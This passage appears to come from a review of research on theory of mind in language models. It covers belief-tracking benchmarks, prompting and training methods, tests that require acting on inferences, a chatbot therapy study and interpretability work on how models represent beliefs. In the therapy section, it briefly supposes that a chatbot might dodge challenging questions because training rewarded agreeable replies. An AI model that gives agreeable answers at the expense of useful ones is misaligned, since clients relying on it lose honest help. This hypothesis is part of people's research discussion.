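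The pattern is not universal. With more effort, o1 got better at true beliefs, though it was still far behind GPT-4o. The reworded ToMi questions may also still have flaws from the originals. But the errors resemble those on TRACE-Bench, where models also made a sophisticated inference when a simple one would do. When asked about emotion regulation, they inferred that people were concealing something when they were not.

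Reasoning helped more clearly on FANToM, which gives credit only for a consistent set of answers. GPT-4o got 11% of the full sets right, compared with 38% for R1 and 44% for o1-preview. Small reasoning models gained much less, and o3-mini got at most 2%.

### What a speaker means by "some"

Understanding what people mean often requires inferring what they know. If a teacher says "some students passed", listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. Linguists call this implied meaning a scalar implicature. It is not part of the literal meaning, since the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed.

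Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how thinking affects the usual inferences from "some" to "not all" and from "or" to "not both" in 40 open models and seven closed ones. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied only the amount of thinking. In 30 of the 40 open models, thinking made the literal reading of one or both words more common. In Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that took "some" to mean "not all" fell by 51 percentage points. GPT-5's share fell by 21 points between its lowest and highest reasoning effort.

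Cutting off the models' reasoning at successive points showed when the change happened. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after the first 128 tokens, and 1% at the end. In two thirds of its chains of thought about "some", it gave the everyday reading at an earlier cutoff but the literal one at the end. A tight output limit is unlikely to explain this result, because the researchers forced an answer at each cutoff and let full chains run up to 8,192 tokens.

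The same models did not become worse at understanding people in general. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Thinking also improved its performance on figurative language. Kou and colleagues think the models use the extra time to check what strictly follows from the words, which weakens an inference that people make by default but helps when only the context supplies the meaning.

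Both readings are legitimate, so the literal one is not exactly a mistake, and not every model moves towards it. Four of the open models took "some" or "or" less literally with thinking, and both versions of DeepSeek-V4 did so for "some". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too when it had to answer yes or no, but not when it had three options. A missing ability does not explain the shift well in the models that do become more literal, since they often reach the everyday reading and then abandon it. Taking the answer after 128 tokens recovered some of these readings and raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5% on questions about whether a sentence with "some" or "or" was an adequate description.

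### Filtering the story

Other experiments give the model a procedure to follow. SimToM, which Alex Wilf and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two prompts. The model first cuts the story down to the events a given character knows about, then answers the question from this shorter version. In the Sally and Anne story, the first step removes the event in which Anne moves the marble, so the basket is the only location left.

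This works less well for nested beliefs. In the cake story, suppose again that Dan secretly watches through the window as Amy puts the cake on the shelf. Amy thinks that Dan thinks the cake is still in the fridge. But both of them saw the move, so filtering the story for either one leaves the move in and gives the wrong answer, the shelf.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, deal with this by filtering repeatedly. Their method, RecToM, has three stages:

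1. The model turns each event into a simple record, such as who is in the room and where the cake is. A program combines these records into a complete history of the story.
2. The model works out which parts of this history the first person in the question could observe. For periods when that person was absent, the method carries their last known version forward and updates it with anything they later hear. The result is the story as that person sees it. The next person's version is then built from this one, and so on along the chain.
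3. The model answers a plain factual question, such as "Where is the cake?", from the last version.

In the example, Amy's version has no one at the window. Dan's version is made from hers, so it ends when he leaves, with the cake in the fridge.

Lei and colleagues tried the method on 400 Hi-ToM questions. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly.

| Model | Chain of thought | SimToM | RecToM |
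|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3 | 91.3 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0 | 83.8 | 99.5 |

The perfect scores are possible only if the 400 questions avoid Hi-ToM's contradictory pairs. They also depend on rules that the task supplies. On Hi-ToM, for instance, people observe what happens in a room while they are in it, everyone notices arrivals and departures, and only the speaker and listener know about a private remark. The model therefore does not have to work out who learns of each kind of event.

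On FANToM's conversations, where this is less clear-cut, GPT-5.4 scored 88.0% with chain of thought, 93.2% with SimToM and 97.5% with RecToM. RecToM's remaining errors were mainly about who had heard what. For example, a model might treat someone who joined near the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question with RecToM, compared with 2,300 with SimToM and 600 with chain of thought. SimToM improved GPT-5.4 more per token than RecToM did, but it made Gemini 3 Flash slightly worse while using more than three times as many tokens as chain of thought. A fairer comparison would let the model use 6,600 tokens to reason in its own way.

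When parts of RecToM were removed, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 4 to 11 points if the model kept a list of the events each person had observed but no running record of where everyone and everything was. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points if the model kept that record but updated it itself, rather than leaving that to the program. These models can evidently carry out the individual steps, but they benefit from having the state of the story written down.

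### Automating inverse planning

Filtering works well for stories in which people either saw an event or did not. It is less useful for inferring motives, where the evidence only makes one answer more likely than another. AutoToM, which Zhining Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies inverse planning to such cases without researchers having to design a new mathematical model for each story.

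AutoToM first uses a language model to identify which mental states could matter to the question and to propose possible values for them. For Ben's smile at Carla's promotion, these might be that he wanted the post or that he did not. The language model then estimates how probable the smile would be in each case, and AutoToM combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. If the result is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or goes further back in the story, perhaps to Ben's application, and repeats the process.

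The advantage of this method over a program such as HopTrace is that it can answer "probably". But it needs a separate estimate for each possibility, so more complicated stories require more computation. Its accuracy also depends on those estimates, which reporting bias could distort.

### Training on stories built to be hard

If models lack an ability, training might supply it. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues created ExploreToM, a program that generates large numbers of difficult stories. A language model first generates a setting with characters, places and objects. The program then builds a plot from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or watching in secret. It records what each character learns from each action, so it can compute the answers to questions about the story automatically. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for sequences of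 actions that a chosen model is likely to get wrong. A language model can then rewrite the plot as a more natural story.

GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time on some of these stories, and Llama 3.1 70B was never right. These scores are low partly because the search selects stories that models fail on. GPT-4o got 67% right when other researchers used a broader sample of ExploreToM questions. The stories also don't always require much layered reasoning. In one, Brody puts a typewriter in a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches, and Evelyn later moves it to a plastic bin. The question is where Evelyn will look for it, and the answer is the bin, where she put it herself. This fits the finding by You and colleagues that ExploreToM's second-order questions usually depend on a single event.

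After Sclar and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on ExploreToM stories, its accuracy on ToMi rose by 27 points. This is a large gain on questions from another source, but ToMi's stories use the same basic actions of entering, leaving and moving objects. The result shows that models can learn to handle such stories, but it is weaker evidence that they understand people better in general.

### Do the gains from reinforcement learning generalise?

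Two 2025 studies trained small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and reached different conclusions. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five models on 3,200 questions of third order or lower from ExploreToM and from Hi-ToM's story generator. Their best model's accuracy rose from 18% to 94.5% on fourth-order questions and from 55% to 81% on ToMi, which was not in the training data.

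Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained seven versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, each on a different combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Training greatly improved performance on the practised tasks, raising accuracy on FANToM's two-option questions, for instance, from 27% to more than 90%. But on OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories not used in training, the seven versions scored 57–62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model with chain of thought. The versions trained on FANToM did not clearly improve even at listing which characters knew a fact from the same conversations.

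The two studies' results conflict less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Lu and colleagues tested generalisation mainly on deeper questions and on stories built from the same few actions. Sarangi and Salam also found large gains on deeper questions, but none on a different kind of story or a different form of answer. In both studies, training transferred to questions similar to those used in training.

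The gains on deeper questions are suspicious because accuracy rose with depth, when deeper questions should be harder. After training on orders one to three, Sarangi and Salam's model answered 73% of first-order questions correctly, 78% of second-order, 87% of third-order and 94% of fourth-order. Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model had found patterns in Hi-ToM's templates, though they do not identify one.

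A simple rule would produce this effect. Suppose five people leave a room one at a time, some of them moving an object before they go, and nobody lies. If the chain of beliefs in a question includes the first person to leave, the correct answer is wherever the object was when that person left. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so always giving that location would be right at least 80% of the time. On third-, second- and first-order questions, the same rule would be right at least 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. It would also get a few more questions right because the object sometimes stays put or returns.

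Sarangi and Salam trained a model only on fourth-order questions, and it scored 86%, 73%, 53% and 35% at those four orders. Before training, it had scored 66% at first order. The trained model's scores are close to what this rule would give, though nobody has shown that the model learned the rule, and some of Hi-ToM's stories are more complicated.

Lu and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. As their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on Hi-ToM from 41% to 79%, its responses became 88% shorter, and the smallest models often wrote little more than the answer. Ordinary training on correct answers, without any reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning and brought a half-billion-parameter model to 88% on fourth-order questions, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

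Their larger models kept writing out reasoning, which seems to have been useful. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the best model's reasoning without the final conclusion, its accuracy rose from 31% to 77%. The reasoning may still have revealed the answer before its last sentence, but GPT-4o-mini reached only 56% with a smaller model's reasoning.

### Training emotional reasoning

Sreedar and colleagues tried to teach small models to reason about feelings. They had a language model invent people with problems, write their conversations with a therapist, and turn these into about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with explanations. They trained four models on these questions and explanations, then tested them on EmoBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

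| Model | Understanding feelings | Choosing a response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 → 21.5 | 13.0 → 60.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 → 15.5 | 40.5 → 62.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0 → 18.0 | 56.5 → 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 → 29.0 | 68.0 → 68.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives Mistral's score for understanding after training as 20.5%, but the improvement stated in its conclusion matches the 15.5% in its results.)

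The two models that began with the lowest scores improved, while Gemma and Qwen hardly changed. Llama's initial 13% on choosing a response is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to produce a valid answer. The researchers report that training made the models better at following the required format. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of Llama's, may therefore have had little to do with emotions. If the training had taught a general skill of emotional reasoning, Gemma and Qwen should have improved too, since neither was near a perfect score.

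### Ability, tracking or choice

Poor tracking is the best-supported explanation for why capable models fail on nested beliefs in written stories. Writing down the state of the story helps them a great deal, and HopTrace's answers became perfect once people had corrected the records. RecToM's few errors on FANToM came mainly from misjudging who had heard what. RecToM's models could do nearly all the updating themselves, which would be surprising if they lacked the ability to reason about beliefs. But researchers had to supply the procedure, so the evidence does not show that the models would have found it unaided.

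In short stories, the problem looks more like a poor choice of when to reason. Claude could explain why Jake would not believe his own label, but only after a second prompt. But more thinking led o3-mini to find false beliefs in stories that had none, and led many models to abandon the ordinary meaning of "some". A missing ability would not explain why the same model answers better when it thinks less.

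It remains plausible that small models lack the ability to do this kind of reasoning. Training can raise their scores greatly, but what they learn seems tied to particular stories and forms of question. For emotions, there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations. TRACER's fixed steps helped GPT-5 explain what caused a feeling but did not correct its tendency to infer concealment. Sreedar and colleagues' training may have taught little beyond how to answer.

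Nearly all of these experiments also tell the model that the task concerns someone's belief, feeling or meaning, so they do not answer Wagner and colleagues' question of whether the model would consider the other person unprompted.

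## Tests in which a model must act on what it infers

Answering a question about a mental state is a different task from using the answer to predict, choose or respond. A model that suggests Ben for the toast at Carla's party may have inferred his feelings incorrectly, failed to consider them, lost track of the fact that he applied, or been unable to plan around the problem. Researchers can distinguish these causes by supplying one of the missing pieces, such as the correct inference, and checking whether the model's choices improve.

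### Predicting and judging behaviour

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models on 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story does not mention what Mary knows, but nobody can see through a Pringles can. Each story has three questions with two possible answers:

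- Awareness: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
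| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, well below the 50% that guessing would yield on each question, because it usually judged characters as if they knew what only the reader knows. On a sample of 50 stories, human participants' accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

GPT-5, which the researchers added after the first version of the paper, did worse on both behaviour and judgment than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from a year earlier. The gap therefore did not steadily close as models improved. The results do not cover any GPT-6 model.

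In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer, reasoning that the neighbour's main concern would be safety. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

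When the prompt included the model's own answer to the awareness question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. GPT-4o scored only 39.2% on judgment when told to think step by step, but 86.7% when told to think carefully about what each person is aware of. These models could use the inference about awareness, but often did not make it until the prompt directed them to it. Wagner and colleagues raised this problem of noticing that a mental state matters.

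Gu and colleagues give an example of the practical risk. An assistant reads that a restaurant's burgers contain a growth hormone and assumes that an athlete who eats there also knows this, so it does not warn him. He then fails a drug test.

### How large is the gap?

The drop in scores from awareness to judgment probably exaggerates the difference between inferring a mental state and applying it. In every SimpleToM story, the main character is unaware of the key fact, so a model could score 100% on the awareness questions by always answering "no". Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness and 22.1% on behaviour, and seems unlikely to have worked out what each character could see. Adding stories in which Mary has already looked inside the can would help to distinguish inference from a bias towards answering "no".

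The judgment question can also be read in more than one way. In one case, Claude reasoned that an action was unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue", which is defensible if the question is about the outcome. But Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three models, and no score rose above 30%.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* defines the gap as a model's accuracy on questions about mental states minus its accuracy on questions that apply them. A small gap can mean that a model does badly on both kinds of question. On SimpleToM, with the behaviour and judgment scores averaged, the gap is 46 points for GPT-5 and 18 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 did worse on all three questions.

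GPT-5's errors look like the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what you know. Yet an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias in GPT-5. The models assigned probabilities to several containers in a false-belief task that psychologists had used with people in 2007. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct container a probability of only 12–35%, while GPT-5 was nearly perfect. That task has a familiar plot about a moved object, whereas nothing in the Pringles story hints that the model should consider what Mary knows.

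### Predicting an opponent and still losing

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because they measure only the ability to predict what others will do. They call this ability literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to a particular partner functional theory of mind. People normally act on their predictions about others, so a test of prediction helps show how they will act. Riemer and colleagues think researchers cannot assume this of models.

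They had models play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of success is regret, or how far a player falls short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (best possible points − points scored) / number of rounds

Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play has an average regret of 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always chosen the best reply to its own prediction. For comparison, they included a simple program that learns from a table of past results.

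| Player | Moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7 | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, so the prompt for choosing a move did not include the model's prediction.

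That is not the whole explanation, because a later model, Llama 3 70B, had trouble even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. Its regret was 0.238, almost three times that of the program, which had to discover the opponent's habit, so a failure to predict the opponent cannot explain the result. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt, and removing the record of earlier rounds helped in the prisoner's dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, however, removing it raised the regret to 1.275, which is worse than random play. The model seems to have relied on repeating moves that had won, and to have struggled to work out the winning move from the payoffs.

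These results are a good reason to test action separately, but "broken" is too strong. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when a person wants only an insight and will make the decision themselves. Their game is also a weak test of inference about minds. Predicting "rock" after fifty rocks requires only continuing a pattern, which is what developers train language models to do. The program that beat most of the models does not represent an opponent's beliefs at all.

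The failure is also less general than it looked in 2024. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 played slightly better than the program, and in Sohail and colleagues' study, GPT-5 outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against much more sophisticated opponents. Riemer and colleagues reply that the DeepSeek model supports their main point, that neither ability guarantees the other, because it played well while predicting badly. The DeepSeek model also did much worse than the program (0.906 against 0.224) when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own.

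### Choosing the same word without talking

A model facing an opponent that repeats itself doesn't have to track what the opponent knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which success depends on what each player knows about the other. The game uses Schelling points, which are options people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find them the obvious choice.

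In one scenario, a model plays a tailor and a copy of it plays a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one. Both learn from the prompt what each player knows.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has only their own profession to go on, and the tailor knows this |
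| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It does not depend on private information |

Fourteen models played 90 games each, covering ten pairs of professions, these three conditions and three kinds of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. In the second condition, most models did so in only about 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless the prompt included an instruction to think about what the other player knew. Even with that instruction, they usually succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in this condition without the instruction.

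The models' written reasoning suggests two sources of failure. Often the model misstated or ignored what the other player knew. In one game, the tailor reasoned, contrary to the prompt, that the surgeon knew its profession, and chose "fabric". In many other failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still did not coordinate, which looks more like a failure to act on an inference.

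This evidence is preliminary. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, classified the errors and was also the best player, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet systematically checked its classifications against human ones. Most of the other models were open-weight with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic. No people played the game, and two strangers might reasonably settle on "stitches" instead of "bicycle", since it is the only word with a clear link to two of the others. However, most failures in that condition came from a player choosing the word for its own profession, which is a poor choice whether the best answer is "stitches" or "bicycle".

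### Changing what others believe

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as agents can give other characters particular beliefs without persuading them in conversation. The test reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model receives a list of beliefs to bring about, and must do so by moving objects and sending characters from room to room.

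One goal requires Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Other goals involve second-order beliefs or combine up to three such requirements.

Slater and colleagues also turned every task into questions. They generated a story in which the goal comes about, then asked the model what each character believed. The table shows the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that people and the four strongest models completed.

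| | By acting | By answering every question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 54.8 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |

Gemini was the best of the six models at answering questions but did much worse than GPT-5 at acting. In 238 of the 292 tasks it failed as an agent, it answered every question about the matching story correctly, so working out beliefs from a finished story was not its main difficulty. Planning still involves some inference about minds, because the agent has to predict how each possible move would change what everyone believes. It also has to achieve all the goals at once, while a model answering questions can take them one at a time.

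GPT-5 did about equally well when acting and when answering questions, but not always on the same tasks. It completed 74 tasks by acting that it failed when answering questions, and the reverse was true of 62. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may prepare them better for tasks that require acting. An agent can also choose a simple way to reach the goal, while the questions are about events that someone else chose.

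True beliefs were easier to create than false ones. People completed 89% of the true-belief tasks and GPT-5 completed 88%. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 86% of them but none of the 440 false-belief tasks. Both kinds of task require a character to see the relevant events, but to create a false belief the agent must also keep the character from seeing something. Second-order goals were about as hard as first-order ones for people and the newer models, but people and all the models did worse as the number of separate goals grew.

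The human score comes from 40 people recruited online, who had one attempt at each task and used a drag-and-drop display instead of text. They had already passed two practice tasks, so they understood the basic idea, but they may not have been very motivated. Slater and colleagues report that people performed more consistently than models across settings such as a hotel and a hospital. On false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate varied by about four percentage points between settings and people's by about two. With only 88 such tasks per setting, chance could explain a difference that small.

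The characters in this test go wherever the agent sends them and have no wishes of their own. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark of functional theory of mind for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Failures in such settings are harder to interpret because an agent may correctly infer what its partner knows and still lose track of an object or take the wrong route.

### A live therapy session

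In a conversation, the other person decides what to reveal, and their next remark depends on the reply they have just received. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* that scored a chatbot's therapy sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The chatbot showed a great deal of empathy but did not consistently adapt the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy to individual users. This therapy helps people notice and question unhelpful patterns of thought.

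Such sessions test things that benchmarks leave out. The chatbot must work out for itself which of the client's beliefs matters, and the relevant facts may come out over half an hour, mixed with irrelevant ones. Its mistakes can also affect what the client says next. A client who feels misunderstood may correct the chatbot, or politely agree and stop volunteering information.

The same richness makes a low score hard to explain. Suppose a client says she avoids parties because people find her dull, and the chatbot suggests a standard exercise of listing evidence for and against that thought. It may have failed to infer that she is really afraid of meeting a former friend. Or it may have inferred this but been unable to adjust the exercise. It may also have lost track of a remark she made twenty minutes earlier, or avoided a more challenging question because its training rewarded agreeable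 replies. Someone rating the session would see all four as poor adaptation.

A high score for empathy is just as ambiguous. "That sounds really painful" suits almost any distressed client, so a chatbot can say it without working out what the pain is about. A model that is good at recognising emotions can also rank low, as GPT-5 did in FACET's conversation ratings.

Researchers could narrow down the causes by pausing a session and asking the chatbot what the client fears and why, much as Slater and colleagues paired each task with questions. If the chatbot answers correctly but its next suggestion is still generic, it is failing to use what it inferred. If it answers incorrectly, giving it a short written summary of what the client has said would help show whether it had lost track of the facts or misunderstood them.

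## Evidence from inside the models

A chatbot's explanation of what its client fears is also generated text, and it may have little to do with how the chatbot chose its last suggestion. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the computation directly. As a model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers use these as input.

### Reading activations and changing them

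Probing tests whether information can be read off a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many stories, label each story (for instance, by whether Sally knows where her marble is), and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier also predicts the labels of new stories well, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

Even when a probe can decode information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, so researchers keep probes simple and often check that they fail on meaningless labels.

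Activation patching tests whether the information affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on two stories, copy the activations from one place in the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the answer changes as predicted, the activations at that place can influence it. A related method, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the activations instead of replacing them.

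### The reader's view and the character's view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained probes to detect whether it was true and whether Noor believed it.

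They probed the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. In Mistral 7B, they could tell from many heads whether the statement was true. Most heads gave them no information about Noor's belief, but they could predict it with more than 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers.

The researchers then steered these heads while the models answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

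| Model and steering | True belief | False belief | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B, towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B, towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B, towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

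Steering towards the character's belief alone did not help, even though probes could detect that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal about reality overrode it. Steering along the combined direction helped Mistral considerably. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but was hardly more likely to get both versions of a story right, so steering may mostly have made it more likely to say that a character was mistaken. Longer reasoning had a similar effect on o3-mini.

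Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed models of several sizes and found that larger and fine-tuned ones represented other people's beliefs better. Control tasks indicated that these representations were not just by-products of accidental correlations, but they were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary, the representation of the all-knowing reader's view stays stable by contrast. The sensitivity of belief representations to wording may be one reason why small changes to a story can disrupt a model's answers about a character.

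### How a model looks back

Probes can find a belief without revealing how the model arrived at it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses patching to reconstruct the steps. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. Under the rules in the prompt, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown".

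The model processes the word "beer" before it reaches the question, so it has to store information that it may need later. Prakash and colleagues found that it does this through a mechanism they call a lookback. The model holds two copies of the same information at different tokens, like the halves of a cloakroom ticket, one pinned to the coat and the other given to its owner. The copy stored with the information to be retrieved, or payload, is the address, and the copy that arrives later is the pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload.

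The "numbers" on these tickets record the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. Binding lookback: at the word "beer", the model has stored "first character, first object" as an address, with "first drink" as the payload. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, which produces a matching pointer at the last token. The model retrieves "first drink".
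2. Answer lookback: "first drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches an address at the word "beer", and the model retrieves the word itself.

A patching experiment gives good evidence for the intermediate step. In one story, the answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee", the second drink. In another, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story.

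When they did this after layer 56 of the 80 layers in Llama 3 70B, the answer became "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activations evidently represented "first drink" but not yet a particular word, and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. A model that only associated cups with coffee would not make this error.

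### When Bob can see Carla

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model makes this update with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. It creates a marker for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence as an address, and passes another to later tokens as a pointer. When the pointer and address match, the model retrieves information that lets it include Carla's action in what Bob knows. That information seems to be Carla's place in the order of characters, but this interpretation is tentative.

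This account was tested by taking a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and patching in activations from one in which he can. Patching the visibility sentence alone at layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens alone after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This is what one would expect if the model has to match information at the visibility sentence with information at the question and answer tokens.

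Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B all used the same mechanism. The researchers chose these models because they answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, with and without visibility sentences, while most of the smaller models tested did not. The researchers then analysed only the stories for which the models answered correctly.

The task is simple even for a false-belief test. Each character handles a different container and nobody moves anything, so Bob can be ignorant but not mistaken. Only the visibility lookback clearly concerns what somebody knows. The model could also use the first two lookbacks to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which is a question about an action.

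Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the mechanism in Llama 3 70B's answers to an existing benchmark, BigToM, which does include false beliefs. The relevant steps happened at similar depths, but the activations encoded the information in different patterns, and the researchers could not repeat all their experiments. When they added a third character, container and drink to their own stories, the three models still succeeded without visibility sentences, but none succeeded reliably when those sentences were included. A mechanism that works for two people therefore may not work for three, let alone for a chain of nested beliefs.

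### One slot for belief and reality

A model that has read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" must keep Anna's belief separate from the cup's actual colour. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) investigated where this happens in versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

The researchers first searched for a small component of the activations that controls which colour the model gives as its answer, which they call a value slot. When they copied this component from a story about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the answer changed to red. A slot found using only questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, and vice versa, with 87–95% of its original effect, so the slot is not specific to beliefs.

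A probe of the same words would have suggested otherwise, because in one of the Qwen models it perfectly distinguished colour words in the sentence about Anna's belief from those in the sentence about reality. But this information was not in the component that controls the answer. Probing results are hard to interpret because a model may not use the information that a probe can decode.

The separation happens instead at the end of the question, where a second component, the router, selects whose version to report. Steele and colleagues demonstrated this with the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour. They inserted a component from a different text, in which someone believed another object was, say, green. In every case the answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, rather than green. The component had carried over the instruction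 to report a belief, but not the colour.

Inserting a component might change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that component, so the researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs. OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing random components of the same size had almost no effect.

In some stories, the model had to infer a character's belief from what she saw. For example, two people paint a cup and Anna sees only one of them. Changing which painter she sees changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases, while an extra sentence about what she saw almost never altered a belief that the text stated outright. The model stored inferred and stated beliefs largely in the same slot.

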